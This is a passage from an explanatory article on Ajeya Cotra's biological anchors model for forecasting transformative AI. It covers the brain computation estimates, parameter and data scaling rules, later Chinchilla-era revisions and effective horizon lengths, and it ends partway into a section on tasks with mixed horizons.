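# How the biological anchors model calculates a forecast for transformative AI

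## What the model forecasts and how its parts connect

The biological anchors model forecasts when AI developers will be able to afford the computation needed to train a transformative AI system, meaning one whose effect on the world is at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. Ajeya Cotra set out the model in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds work on risks from advanced AI, among other causes. Nobody had trained a transformative system by then, so Cotra used the human brain and its evolutionary history as reference points for how much computation training would take. These anchors are quantities from biology, such as the amount of computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood.

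### The report and its files

The report is dated July 2020. The research organisation Epoch AI puts its length at more than 200 pages, including appendices. Cotra split it into four online documents. Part 1, "Overview, conceptual foundations, and runtime computation", sets up the framework and estimates how much computation a transformative model would use while running. Part 2 estimates how much data the model would need for training. Part 3 uses both estimates to calculate how much computation the training would take, and Part 4, "Timelines estimates and responses to objections", uses that result to forecast dates.

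The calculation is in two further files. A Python notebook estimates how much computation training would take, and a template spreadsheet produces the dates and has cells where readers can enter their own assumptions. Cotra also filled in the spreadsheet three times, for a best guess, a conservative forecast and an aggressive one.

Cotra released the report as a draft. According to a notice at the start of Part 3, the work does not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view, and although the project grew out of discussions with two technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, the conclusions are Cotra's own. In the forum post announcing the draft, Cotra called the numbers "very much in flux" and asked readers not to share key graphics on social media.

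When Daniel Filan interviewed Cotra about the model's purpose in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she said the most important question for Open Philanthropy's grants was whether transformative AI could plausibly arrive within 10 to 20 years. The organisation had been assuming, based on a 2016 blog post by her colleague Holden Karnofsky, that the chance by 2036 was at least 10%. A credible case for that figure would justify spending more on AI risk and directing the money to existing researchers and institutions. Cotra said that if the earliest plausible date had been 30 years away, slower investments such as work with high school students would have looked better.

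### What counts as transformative

Cotra expresses the comparison with the Industrial Revolution as a growth rate. Transformative AI is software that makes the world economy grow ten times faster, doubling about every two and a half years instead of every 25. The definition doesn't specify how the software works, so many specialised programs that together had this effect would qualify.

Forecasting training costs requires a more specific target, so Cotra uses the transformative model, a single trained model that would have the same effect once many copies of it were running. She pictures a virtual worker that can do whatever a human can do remotely, about as well, as quickly and as cheaply. She thinks such a model would be enough but not quite necessary, since a model with some gaps might make up for them with superhuman abilities elsewhere. An automated scientist that sped up research by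 much more than ten times would also be enough.

The biological anchors model forecasts the year in which some AI project can first afford the computation to train a transformative model. This is a proxy for when transformative AI arrives. It might arrive earlier through a cluster of cheaper specialised models, or later if suitable data or training environments are in short supply. Epoch AI gives reasons to think the proxy is informative anyway. Several methods that succeeded in the 2010s were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had enough computing power to run them at scale. Computation also has a standard unit, which data and algorithms lack.

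The approach has a precursor in forecasts from the 1990s, which Cotra associates with Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil. Those forecasters estimated the computing power of the human brain, followed the falling price of hardware, and expected human-level AI once that much computing power cost $1,000 or $10,000. They tended to put the date between 2010 and 2030. Cotra told Filan that this method left out most of the cost. A computer that could run a brain-like program is of little use until someone finds the program. In machine learning, people find it through training, which takes vastly more computation than running the trained program for a second. In most of her report, Cotra tries to estimate what that training would cost.

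### Units and terms

The unit of computation throughout is the FLOP, a single floating-point arithmetic operation such as a multiplication or addition. In a simple neural network, each parameter (a number adjusted during training) takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per input, so a network with a million parameters uses about two million FLOP per input. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. The brain figure is a rate, in FLOP/s, while the computation required for training is a total, in FLOP.

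The totals are so large and uncertain that Cotra mostly counts in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. An increase from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP is seven orders of magnitude, or a factor of ten million.

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a human processes in one second. People read about three or four words a second, so for a language model a subjective second is the time it takes to read three or four words. In an example from Cotra, quoted by Epoch AI, a model that runs on 1,000 times the brain's FLOP/s but reads 3,000 to 4,000 words a second uses about as many FLOP per subjective second as a human. Measuring FLOP this way adjusts for speed, so a model doesn't seem larger just because it runs faster.

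Cotra often expresses uncertainty with a log-uniform distribution, which gives equal probability to each order of magnitude in a range. For example, a duration that is log-uniform between 1 and 1,000 seconds is equally likely to fall between 1 and 10 seconds, between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000, and its median is about 32 seconds. An ordinary uniform distribution over the same range would have a median near 500 seconds and put less than 1% of its probability below 10.

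### The two halves of the calculation

The notebook estimates the 2020 training requirement, which is the FLOP needed to train a transformative model with the algorithms and architectures of 2020. The estimate is a probability distribution that Cotra told Filan spans about 22 orders of magnitude. The spreadsheet imports this distribution and combines it with projections for 2025 to 2100 of how much computation will cost, how much someone would spend on one training run, and how far better algorithms will have reduced the requirement.

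| Step | Input | Operation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Model size | Brain computation, about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | Adjust for how 2020 architectures compare with the brain | FLOP per subjective second, median about 10¹⁶ |
| 2. Training data | Model size; time needed to get useful feedback | Estimate the parameter count, then apply a scaling rule fitted to existing models | Amount of training experience |
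| 3. Requirement under each anchor | Steps 1 and 2, or a biological total taken directly | Multiply computation per subjective second by subjective seconds of training, or adjust the biological total | Six distributions over training FLOP |
| 4. Combined requirement | The six distributions and a weight for each | Cut back amounts that companies could already afford, then take a weighted mixture | The 2020 training requirement |
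| 5. Affordable computation | Price trend, spending trend, cap set by the largest economy's GDP | Multiply dollars by FLOP per dollar | FLOP one training run can buy, by year |
| 6. Algorithmic progress | A halving time and a limit for each anchor | Shrink the requirement over time | Reduced requirement, by year |
| 7. Comparison | Steps 4, 5 and 6 | Find the share of the distribution that is affordable | A probability for each year |

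The last step can be written in one line. Let $R_i$ be the 2020 training requirement under anchor $i$ and $w_i$ the probability Cotra gives that anchor. For year $t$, let $D_t$ be the dollars available for one run, $C_t$ the FLOP each dollar buys, and $G_{i,t}$ the factor by which algorithms have improved since 2020. Then

$$P(\text{affordable by year } t) = \sum_i w_i \, P\left(R_i \le D_t \times C_t \times G_{i,t}\right)$$

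The product on the right is effective compute, which is the number of FLOP a budget buys multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. Dividing the training requirement by that gain instead gives the same answer. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that training would take 10³¹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, that algorithms have since become ten times more efficient, and that a developer can spend $10 billion at 10¹⁹ FLOP per dollar. The developer can buy 10²⁹ FLOP but needs 10³⁰, so the run costs ten times what the developer can spend. Comparing the effective compute of 10³⁰ FLOP with the original requirement of 10³¹ gives the same ratio.

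The template's starting values for 2025 are $1 billion for the largest training run and 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, which together buy 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The lowest of the six anchors has a median of about 10²⁸ FLOP, which would cost $25 billion at that price without better algorithms. More demanding cases are much more expensive. Karnofsky estimated in *Forecasting transformative AI* that, as of 2021, training a model ten times the size of a human brain on tasks where each attempt takes days, weeks or months of thought would cost around a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world.

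The spreadsheet uses single values for the price of compute, spending and the rate of algorithmic progress, so the spread in the final forecast comes from uncertainty about the compute requirement. To test a different spending trend, for example, a user has to change the value and recalculate the forecast. Cotra did this in the conservative and aggressive versions of the spreadsheet.

### The six anchors

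Each anchor is a hypothesis about which biological quantity best indicates the 2020 training requirement. Three of them differ only in the effective horizon length, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. From the cheapest median to the most expensive, they are:

- Lifetime anchor: training takes about as much computation as a human brain performs from birth to age 32, adjusted upward for less efficient algorithms.
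- Short-horizon neural network: training a model somewhat larger than the brain, with an effective horizon of 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds.
- Genome anchor: the model runs on as much computation as in the neural network cases but has only about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.
- Medium-horizon neural network: the same as the short-horizon case, with a horizon between about 17 subjective minutes and 12 subjective days.
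- Long-horizon neural network: the same again, with a horizon that can reach 32 subjective years.
- Evolution anchor: training takes about as much computation as all animal nervous systems have performed since the first neurons.

The medians range from about 10²⁸ FLOP for the lifetime anchor to about 10⁴¹ for the evolution anchor. Cotra puts most of her weight on the three neural network cases and reserves 10% for the possibility that all six are too low. In that case, the model counts transformative AI as not arriving this century, which Cotra describes as a somewhat conservative assumption.

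### Why the requirement stays fixed at 2020

The computation needed to train a transformative model depends on the algorithms available, so Cotra estimates it for a fixed date. Using the brain's computation directly would give the same requirement for 1980 as for 2020, ignoring forty years of research on algorithms. She instead estimates how much larger than the brain a model would have to be with the architectures of 2020, allowing researchers roughly two to five years to work out a design. The spreadsheet accounts for all later improvement in algorithms.

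The fixed date also lets Cotra use evidence from past training runs. The 2019 run that used the most computation trained AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft, with about 10²³ FLOP at a cost of around $1 million. If that much computation had been enough for a transformative model, some company would probably have built one, so she sets the probability of a requirement below 10²³ FLOP to roughly zero. The same cutoff would be a mistake for 2040, because better algorithms could by then make a previously inadequate amount of computation sufficient. She notes that the distributions for later years may well include amounts smaller than AlphaStar's.

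Keeping the two kinds of estimate separate is also useful because they rest on different evidence. Someone who accepts the brain comparison but expects faster algorithmic progress can change only the estimate of algorithmic progress.

The separation is incomplete, though. Cotra expects researchers to find ways of training models on shorter stretches of experience, for example by having people reward behaviour that tends to lead to good results later, and she thinks such methods are more plausible in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. She concedes that a more accurate model would shift probability towards shorter horizons over time. In her model, each anchor's horizon range stays fixed, and such progress can enter only as part of a general fall in the FLOP required.

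### The headline result

With Cotra's preferred inputs, the median year in which training a transformative model becomes affordable is 2052, according to Epoch AI, and the cumulative probability reaches 10% in 2031. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 for transformative AI itself, to avoid false precision. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that she had moved her median to 2040 by 2022 and concludes that a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible.

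## Estimating the size of a transformative model

Cotra measures the size of a transformative model by F, the number of FLOP it performs per subjective second, and P, its number of parameters. A larger F increases the computation needed for each subjective second of training, and a larger P increases the amount of training data needed. Her median values are about 10¹⁶ for F and 3 × 10¹⁴ for P. She gets F by adjusting an estimate of the brain's computing power, then calculates P from the ratio of F to P in existing neural networks.

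### Carlsmith's estimate for the brain

Cotra took the brain estimate from her colleague Joseph Carlsmith. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to perform any cognitive task the human brain can, given the right software. After consulting more than 30 experts, he concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and he put the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10%.

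This is a narrower claim than "the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s". Carlsmith compares his question to asking how many bricks are needed to bridge a river that has only one bridge. Counting the bricks in that bridge gives a sufficient number, but a better engineer might need fewer. If the existing bridge is steel, no single number of bricks is "equivalent" to it. Similarly, an estimate based on the brain gives an amount of computation that is sufficient but may not be the minimum. Carlsmith also assumes that the computer has all the memory and internal bandwidth it needs, which real machines often lack.

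Carlsmith gave most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which means adding up the computation needed to model the brain's signalling. Neurons signal with electrical pulses called spikes, which reach other neurons through junctions called synapses. His shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), estimates that the brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and that each neuron fires roughly 0.1 to 1 times a second. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses every second. Simple models of how a spike affects the receiving neuron need one FLOP per spike, and Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the real process is more complicated. Multiplying the two ranges gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

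A model of the brain also has to calculate when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this, which for 10¹¹ neurons again comes to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He is less sure about learning, the changes in synapses and neurons that store experience, but thinks various models of it would fit within the same range.

The brain has other ways of signalling, including chemicals that diffuse between cells and non-neuronal cells called glia. Carlsmith thinks some of these matter for what the brain can do but doubts that they add much to the total computation, because they tend to be slower, rarer or less precisely targeted than spikes. Glia are about as numerous as neurons, so even if each one took as much computation to model as a neuron, including them would less than double the total.

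Cotra summarized the argument for Filan. Each synapse fires about once a second and performs one to ten FLOP per firing, which comes to around 10¹⁵ FLOP/s across the brain. The brain has about a thousand times as many synapses as neurons, so the processes inside a neuron would dominate the total only if they took more than a thousand times as much computation as a synapse firing.

The usual objection is that the brain is too impressive and too poorly understood for such a simple count, which must be missing a lot of computation. Some evidence supports this. Beniaguev and colleagues, whose 2020 work Carlsmith discusses, needed a very large neural network to reproduce the behaviour of a detailed model of one cortical neuron. Using a network that size for every neuron would take about 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith gives the result little weight on its own, partly because the network had to predict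 the neuron's voltage and individual spikes very precisely, and a smaller network might be good enough.

Other considerations point to lower numbers. Neurons are noisy and often redundant, so modelling every neuron may be unnecessary. Counting low-level parts can also overstate a machine's capacity. For example, simulating every transistor in a chip would take far more FLOP/s than the chip performs. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower numbers more convincing than those for higher ones.

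### Checks from other methods

Carlsmith compared the mechanistic estimate with three other kinds of evidence. His main results cover an enormous range.

| Basis of the estimate | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Spikes through synapses and neuron firing | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Edge and motion detection in the retina, scaled up | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Neural networks that predict the retina's output, scaled up | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
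| Image classifiers compared with the visual cortex | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Upper limits based on the brain's energy use | 10¹⁹ to 7 × 10²¹ |
| Communication in the brain compared with a graphics processor | 10¹⁴ or less |
| Communication in the brain compared with supercomputers | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

The retina and visual cortex estimates use the functional method, which finds a part of the brain whose job a computer can roughly do and scales up from there. Carlsmith's middle case for the visual cortex starts with the image classifier EfficientNet-B2, which takes about 10⁹ FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching their pace takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith assumes that fully human-level recognition would take 100 times as much, or 10¹² FLOP/s, and that the brain does it with 0.01% to 0.1% of its capacity. Dividing by that fraction gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for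 the whole brain. The result fits the mechanistic range well, but Carlsmith describes the two assumptions as "very made-up", and changing them moves the estimate by orders of magnitude.

For the upper limits, Carlsmith uses Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy physically needed to erase one bit of information. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which at body temperature is enough for at most 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures a second. If the brain erases at least one bit for every FLOP that a computer would need to replace it, then 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s is enough to replace the brain. Physics doesn't guarantee that assumption, because in theory a computer can perform any calculation while erasing very few bits. Even so, several experts told Carlsmith they were confident that the true requirement is far below this limit.

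The communication method compares how much information the brain and a computer can each move around, and assumes that both have a similar balance between moving information and processing it. Carlsmith had not checked the resulting estimates closely and gave them little weight.

The estimate is imprecise. Carlsmith notes that he isn't a neuroscientist, that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question, and that the experts he reached may favour lower figures than the field as a whole. The main reasons for choosing 10¹⁵ are that it falls in the middle of the mechanistic range and that the other methods give no strong reason to change it.

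### From the brain to a model built in 2020

Carlsmith's figure assumes the right software, but a model trained with 2020 architectures might use computation much less efficiently than the brain does. Carlsmith discusses this difference in an appendix on what people mean by the brain's FLOP/s. The definition there most directly relevant to forecasting AI is the computation used by the first human-built systems that can do the brain's tasks. He thinks scaling up from existing AI systems is especially relevant to estimating that number, and counting spikes is less relevant.

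Cotra told Filan that she makes two adjustments to the estimate for the brain. She raises it by a couple of orders of magnitude because human technology tends to be that much worse than its natural counterparts. She then lowers it by about one order of magnitude, since a transformative model doesn't have to be quite as capable as a brain or do quite as many things. Together, the adjustments raise the estimate by one order of magnitude, from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶.

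The comparison with nature draws on a brief investigation by Paul Christiano. By Cotra's summary, human-made artefacts tend to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run as their natural counterparts, and 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture. Eyes, for instance, are smaller than cameras, have sharper vision, and take far fewer calories to make. Cotra thinks the brain's FLOP/s are more like the energy an organ uses to run than the energy it takes to build one, so the smaller gap is the relevant one. When Filan asked how evolution could outdo intelligent designers, she said that evolution had billions of years, while a tiny fraction of humanity has worked on cameras for about a hundred.

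Comparisons between technology and nature are fairly weak evidence about neural networks, because a camera's energy use has little bearing on how many FLOP a network needs to match a piece of brain. The results also depend heavily on the choice of measure. Solar panels turn sunlight into energy more efficiently than leaves do but are far more expensive to manufacture, so they could count as better or worse than nature. Cotra calls her reasons for the adjustment qualitative, and the factor of ten is best read as a judgement that 2020 architectures were somewhat worse than the brain and improving.

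The uncertainty around 10¹⁶ is much larger than the adjustment. Cotra told Filan that the brain estimate alone is uncertain by a couple of orders of magnitude, which she represents with a log-normal distribution (a bell curve when plotted in orders of magnitude). She then adds her uncertainty about how a transformative model would compare with the brain. In Part 3, she puts this at about three orders of magnitude on either side, so even if the brain figure were exactly right, F could plausibly lie between 10¹³ and 10¹⁹. More of the spread comes from comparing machine learning models with brains than from the brain estimate itself.

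Errors in F also grow later in the calculation. In the neural network cases, a model with a larger F has more parameters and needs more data, so multiplying F by ten multiplies the training requirement by about 100.

### From computation to parameters

To get from F to P, Cotra relies on the ratio of FLOP to parameters staying roughly constant as researchers build larger neural networks of the same type. A simple feedforward network performs about two FLOP per parameter on each forward pass (one run from input to output) whatever its size, so one that performs twice as many FLOP has twice as many parameters. Convolutional networks, common in image processing, perform many more FLOP per parameter, but their ratio stays roughly constant too. The ratio is also broadly constant for recurrent networks and transformers, the architecture behind modern language models.

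Cotra estimates that typical architectures use between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter per forward pass. Some networks use more than 100, but these are usually pure image-processing models, which she thinks resemble a transformative model less than language models or game-playing systems do.

The other thing she needs is the number of forward passes per second. If c is the number of FLOP per parameter per pass and r is the number of passes per subjective second, then

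$$P = \frac{F}{c \times r}$$

Cotra expects 0.1 to 10 passes a second to be enough, and gives three arguments.

- **Synapses.** If parameters are like synapses, the model should use each parameter about as often as a synapse fires. The rate she quotes from Carlsmith is 0.1 to 2 times a second.
- **Language.** If the model handles one piece of text per pass, then keeping up with a person takes a few passes a second. People speak about 2.5 words a second and read about 4, and a good typist manages slightly more than one.
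- **Reaction time.** If each pass produces one action, then matching an average human reaction time of 250 milliseconds takes 4 passes a second. Fighter pilots and the best video game players get close to 100 milliseconds, which takes 10.

These figures assume that the model runs at human speed. A developer can run the same network faster, and would often have to during training. Cotra expects that training with the longest horizons would require thousands of passes per second, because otherwise it would take too long.

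Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. A model with an F of 10¹⁶ would then have between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. The midpoint of the range, in orders of magnitude, is 10 FLOP per parameter per second, which would give 10¹⁵ parameters. Cotra uses a somewhat higher ratio because she expects researchers to push it up where they can, since a model with fewer parameters needs less data. She settles on 1.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 30:

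$$P \approx \frac{10^{16}}{10^{1.5}} \approx 3 \times 10^{14}$$

The estimated parameter count, P, is about 200,000 times that of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It is also close to the number of synapses in the brain, although Cotra didn't set P equal to the synapse count. This similarity only modestly supports the estimate, because synapse counts already went into the brain figure and one of the arguments about passes per second.

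An ordinary language model would have a ratio lower than 30. At 2 FLOP per parameter per pass and 4 passes a second, it would perform 8 FLOP per parameter per second. An F of 10¹⁶ would then imply a little over 10¹⁵ parameters, about four times Cotra's median. Her choice therefore reflects some optimism that researchers will find ways to do more computation with each parameter.

As a simplification, Cotra gives P the same distribution as F, shifted down by 1.5 orders of magnitude. The possible ratios of F to P span four orders of magnitude, but the model uses a single ratio, so all the uncertainty in P comes from F.

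### Where the fixed ratio breaks down

The ratio of computation to parameters describes the networks that researchers had built by 2020, and a future model need not follow it. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, did a lot of computation with a small set of learned parameters, such as how much a safe king is worth compared with control of the centre. Most of its ability came from ordinary programming. The genome anchor assumes a far more extreme ratio than that of ordinary neural networks, so it uses its own parameter count.

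Mixture-of-experts models depart from the ratio in the other direction, performing fewer FLOP per parameter in each pass. They contain many groups of parameters, called experts, and send each piece of text through only a few of them. Cotra cites GShard, a 2020 model of this kind, as an exception to her rule.

By 2025, mixture-of-experts designs had become common among large models with published weights. Meta's Llama 4, Alibaba's largest Qwen3 model and OpenAI's gpt-oss models all use them. Developers of closed models often don't disclose their architectures, so the share of all leading models that use these designs is harder to establish.

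The larger gpt-oss model has about 117 billion parameters but uses only about 5 billion on each pass. At 2 FLOP per active parameter, it performs less than 0.1 FLOP per total parameter per pass, which is less than a tenth of the bottom of Cotra's range. A model with the same proportions and an F of 10¹⁶, running at 4 passes a second, would have about 3 × 10¹⁶ total parameters, roughly a hundred times Cotra's median. It would use a little over 10¹⁵ of them on each pass, the same as the plain language model. P for a mixture-of-experts model therefore depends heavily on whether one counts all the parameters or only the active ones, and Cotra's single ratio doesn't distinguish between them.

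## Estimating how much training data the model needs

Cotra calculates the number of data points the model needs, D, from its parameter count, P:

$$D = K P^{\alpha}$$

K and α are constants. A data point is a stretch of experience that ends in useful feedback, and it can be as short as reading one word or as long as an animal's life. If each data point lasts H subjective seconds, the model needs H × D subjective seconds of training experience, and multiplying that by F gives the training FLOP.

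By 2020, researchers had measured how data needs grow with model size for several kinds of network, so K and α have some experimental basis. H has much less, and Cotra calls it her biggest source of uncertainty in the neural network cases. She considers anything from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible.

### How data needs grow with model size

The exponent α sets how quickly the data requirement grows with model size. If α is 1, a model with ten times as many parameters needs ten times as much data. If α is 0.8, it needs about 6.3 times as much, so the data per parameter falls as models get larger. K sets the overall amount of data, and researchers choose it so that the formula fits models they have already trained.

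In Part 2, Cotra started from learning theory, the mathematical study of how much data a learning algorithm needs. Many of its results imply that the number of examples needed to reach a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of parameters, which means an α of 1. She treated this as weak evidence. Epoch's *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* points out that researchers dispute how well the classical theory applies to deep learning.

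The most relevant experiments at the time were on language models. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that a model's error falls smoothly as its parameters, data and computation increase. Its results imply two values of α. The value is about 0.74 if the goal is to have enough data to stop a larger model from overfitting, which means memorising its training examples instead of learning patterns that apply to new ones. A model eight times larger then needs about five times as much data. The value is only about 0.37 if the goal is to get the lowest error from a fixed amount of computation, because larger models learned more from each example and developers could stop training them early.

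An earlier paper by Hestness and colleagues, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), implies a much higher α of about 1.39 across a range of tasks. Cotra gave it less weight because it measured the smallest dataset that a model couldn't overfit, without using the standard techniques that discourage memorising. Kaplan and colleagues used those techniques and measured the data needed to reach a target level of performance, which is closer to what the forecast requires. Cotra settled on a median α of 0.8, with a wide spread that left substantial probability on values of 1 or more. She expected training to use each example roughly once, so she included repeated passes over the data in the uncertainty about K rather than modelling them separately.

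Part 3 contains a worked example with K = 1,700 and α = 0.8. At the median model size, these values give

$$D = 1700 \times (3 \times 10^{14})^{0.8} \approx 6.5 \times 10^{14}$$

or roughly two data points per parameter. A human brain learns from far less. By age 32, a person has lived through about 10⁹ seconds and has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, so there are at least 100,000 synapses for every second of experience. The scaling law assumes that a transformative model would need data in the way that the neural networks of 2020 did.

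### What later scaling research changed

Hoffmann and colleagues revised the rule for language models in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They found that a developer with a larger computing budget should increase parameters and data in equal proportion, which means an α of 1. The best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter, where a token is a word or piece of a word. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters that was trained with about as much computation but on only 300 billion tokens.

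They traced the disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues partly to the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the parameters. Developers normally lower it gradually over a training run. Kaplan and colleagues had lowered it on the same schedule for all their models, so measurements taken partway through a run did not accurately show how well a model could have done with that much data.

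If one token counts as one data point, the two rules compare as follows.

| Model size | Data points with K = 1,700 and α = 0.8 | Per parameter | Data points at 20 per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters (GPT-2) | 3.7 × 10¹⁰ | 25 | 3 × 10¹⁰ |
| 175 billion (GPT-3) | 1.7 × 10¹² | 10 | 3.5 × 10¹² |
| 3 × 10¹⁴ (Cotra's median) | 6.5 × 10¹⁴ | 2 | 6 × 10¹⁵ |

The rules nearly agree for a model the size of GPT-2, but they differ by a factor of two at GPT-3's size and by a factor of about nine at Cotra's median model size. The gap grows with model size because the rules have slightly different exponents, and the forecast extends them to a model more than a thousand times larger than GPT-3.

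The increase is probably more than ninefold, though, because the worked example uses higher values than the main forecast. Part 2's median is only about 10¹³ data points for a model of this size, and working backwards from the median training requirements in Part 3 gives between 3 × 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁴. At 20 data points per parameter, the model would need between 20 and 600 times as much data as these figures.

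The new rule from Hoffmann and colleagues pushes Cotra's forecast later, even though a way to get a better model from the same computation should bring transformative AI closer. The comparison with the brain fixes the size of the model, so a rule that calls for more data per parameter can only increase the computation needed for training. To count the finding as progress, a user of Cotra's method would also have to reduce the estimated model size, on the grounds that a smaller model trained on more data can do the same work. Chinchilla, for example, beat Gopher with a quarter of the parameters. The delay is smaller than it would otherwise be because Cotra's wide distribution for α already gave considerable weight to values around 1.

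Later work has supported the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter for ordinary language models but made it less useful as a general rule. Researchers who tried to reproduce one of Hoffmann's three methods found inconsistencies in the published numbers, though their corrected version also gave a ratio of about 20. The ratio only minimizes the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance, and many developers go far beyond it because a smaller model takes less compute to run. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. A developer who is short of data can instead train a larger model on fewer tokens, using more compute. Mixture-of-experts models have their own scaling laws.

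There is still no settled explanation of why the laws hold. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* describes the mechanisms behind language models' learning as not yet understood. Other researchers have fitted curves whose slope changes at one or more points. If the slope changes somewhere between GPT-3 and a model of 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, neither rule would predict it. Epoch found that the exponents measured for different tasks are often far from 1, but suspects many of the measurements are wrong, since even leading research teams had made mistakes in their measurements for language. The reviewer still thought an α of 1 was more likely than not.

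### Effective horizon length

The effective horizon length, H, is the average amount of experience needed to tell, with a fixed level of confidence, whether a small change to the model helped. Predicting the next word has a very short horizon because the model gets feedback immediately after each guess. Natural selection has a very long one because an animal lives for months or years before it reproduces or fails to. Cotra gave Filan two examples in between: a ten-minute game of StarCraft, where the only feedback is who won, and an hour spent on a maths problem before checking the answer.

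The horizon depends on more than the length of the task. In a passage from Part 1 quoted in AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, Cotra lists several factors, including how rarely the model gets reliable feedback, how long an action takes to have its full effect, how much luck affects the result, and whether some rare situations matter a great deal. A long task with frequent, accurate feedback can have a short horizon. For example, someone training a robot to make coffee could reward it only for the finished cup, but rewarding each step in the right direction would shorten the horizon considerably.

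In reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error from rewards, developers often set the horizon through the discount factor, a number γ slightly below 1 that makes each later reward count for less. Most of the weight then falls on rewards in the next 1/(1 − γ) steps, so a γ of 0.99 gives a horizon of about 100 steps. Cotra told Filan that systems playing Atari games in 2015 had discount factors that gave them horizons of roughly seven seconds. By 2020, the systems playing StarCraft and Dota, another strategy game, had horizons of five to ten minutes.

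Cotra used this trend to explain why she treated horizon length separately from other kinds of noise. An image classifier that gets feedback on only 10% of its images needs more images, but it can process them all in parallel. Cotra was willing to assume that this kind of noise would be about as common in future tasks as in past ones. She didn't assume the same about horizon length, because researchers were moving to tasks with longer horizons. A scaling law fitted to existing models would therefore tend to underestimate how much training those tasks need.

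The formula also assumes that the total amount of experience grows in proportion to the horizon, so doubling H doubles the computation needed for training. Cotra expected this to hold in clean artificial cases. For example, she predicted that inserting a blank frame between every two frames of an Atari game would double the training computation. Epoch cites theoretical work that supports the assumption for reinforcement learning, where rewards that depend on longer sequences of actions give noisier signals about which way to adjust the model. It is unknown whether the relationship stays proportional for complicated tasks. Some training methods might get much more out of a long task than a single piece of feedback at the end.

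Cotra's horizon describes the feedback a model needs while it is learning, but "time horizon" now often refers to what a trained model can do. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, uses the term for the length of the tasks a model can complete with a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. A model could complete a ten-hour task without ever having trained on ten-hour data points.

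### The three ranges

Each of the three neural network anchors has its own range of horizons, with a log-uniform distribution. Cotra calls the division somewhat arbitrary.

| Range | Shortest horizon | Longest horizon | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second | 1,000 seconds (17 minutes) | 32 seconds |
| Medium | 1,000 seconds (17 minutes) | 10⁶ seconds (12 days) | 8.8 hours |
| Long | 10⁶ seconds (12 days) | 10⁹ seconds (32 years) | 1 year |

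All the horizons are measured in subjective time. The bottom of the short range is close to the shortest horizons of existing machine learning problems. The top of the long range is longer than a person in prehistoric conditions would have needed to grow up and have children.

Part 3 misprints the lower end of the long range as 8.8 subjective hours, which is the median of the medium range. The lower end should be 10⁶ seconds, because Part 3 also states that each range spans three orders of magnitude and that the long range has a median of about a year. Epoch AI also gives the long range as 10⁶ to 10⁹ seconds.

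Each range has a median horizon 1,000 times longer than the one before, so training takes 1,000 times as much experience. With 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points, training takes about 660 million subjective years of experience at a horizon of 32 seconds and 650 trillion at a horizon of one year.

Cotra's estimate for a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person shows how the horizon length affects training cost. People need several hours to get good at a new game, and she sets the horizon at one hour. She assumes a model between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with 3 × 10⁹ parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second. The scaling law gives about 6.5 × 10¹⁰ data points, or over seven million years of play. Training would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost around $200 million at an optimistic 2020 price. (The printed formula has 10¹¹ where the parameter count should be,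 but the printed answer is correct for 3 × 10⁹.) With a one-second horizon, the same model would cost less than $100,000 to train.

### Tasks with a mixture of horizons

Real tasks involve skills that play out over different lengths of time. A StarCraft player needs quick reflexes throughout the game, tactics several times a game, and an overall strategy. A language model has to learn grammar, which can be checked within a sentence, and how to keep a character consistent throughout a novel. The effective horizon of such a task is an average over all the data points, and Cotra had heard three views about what that average would be.

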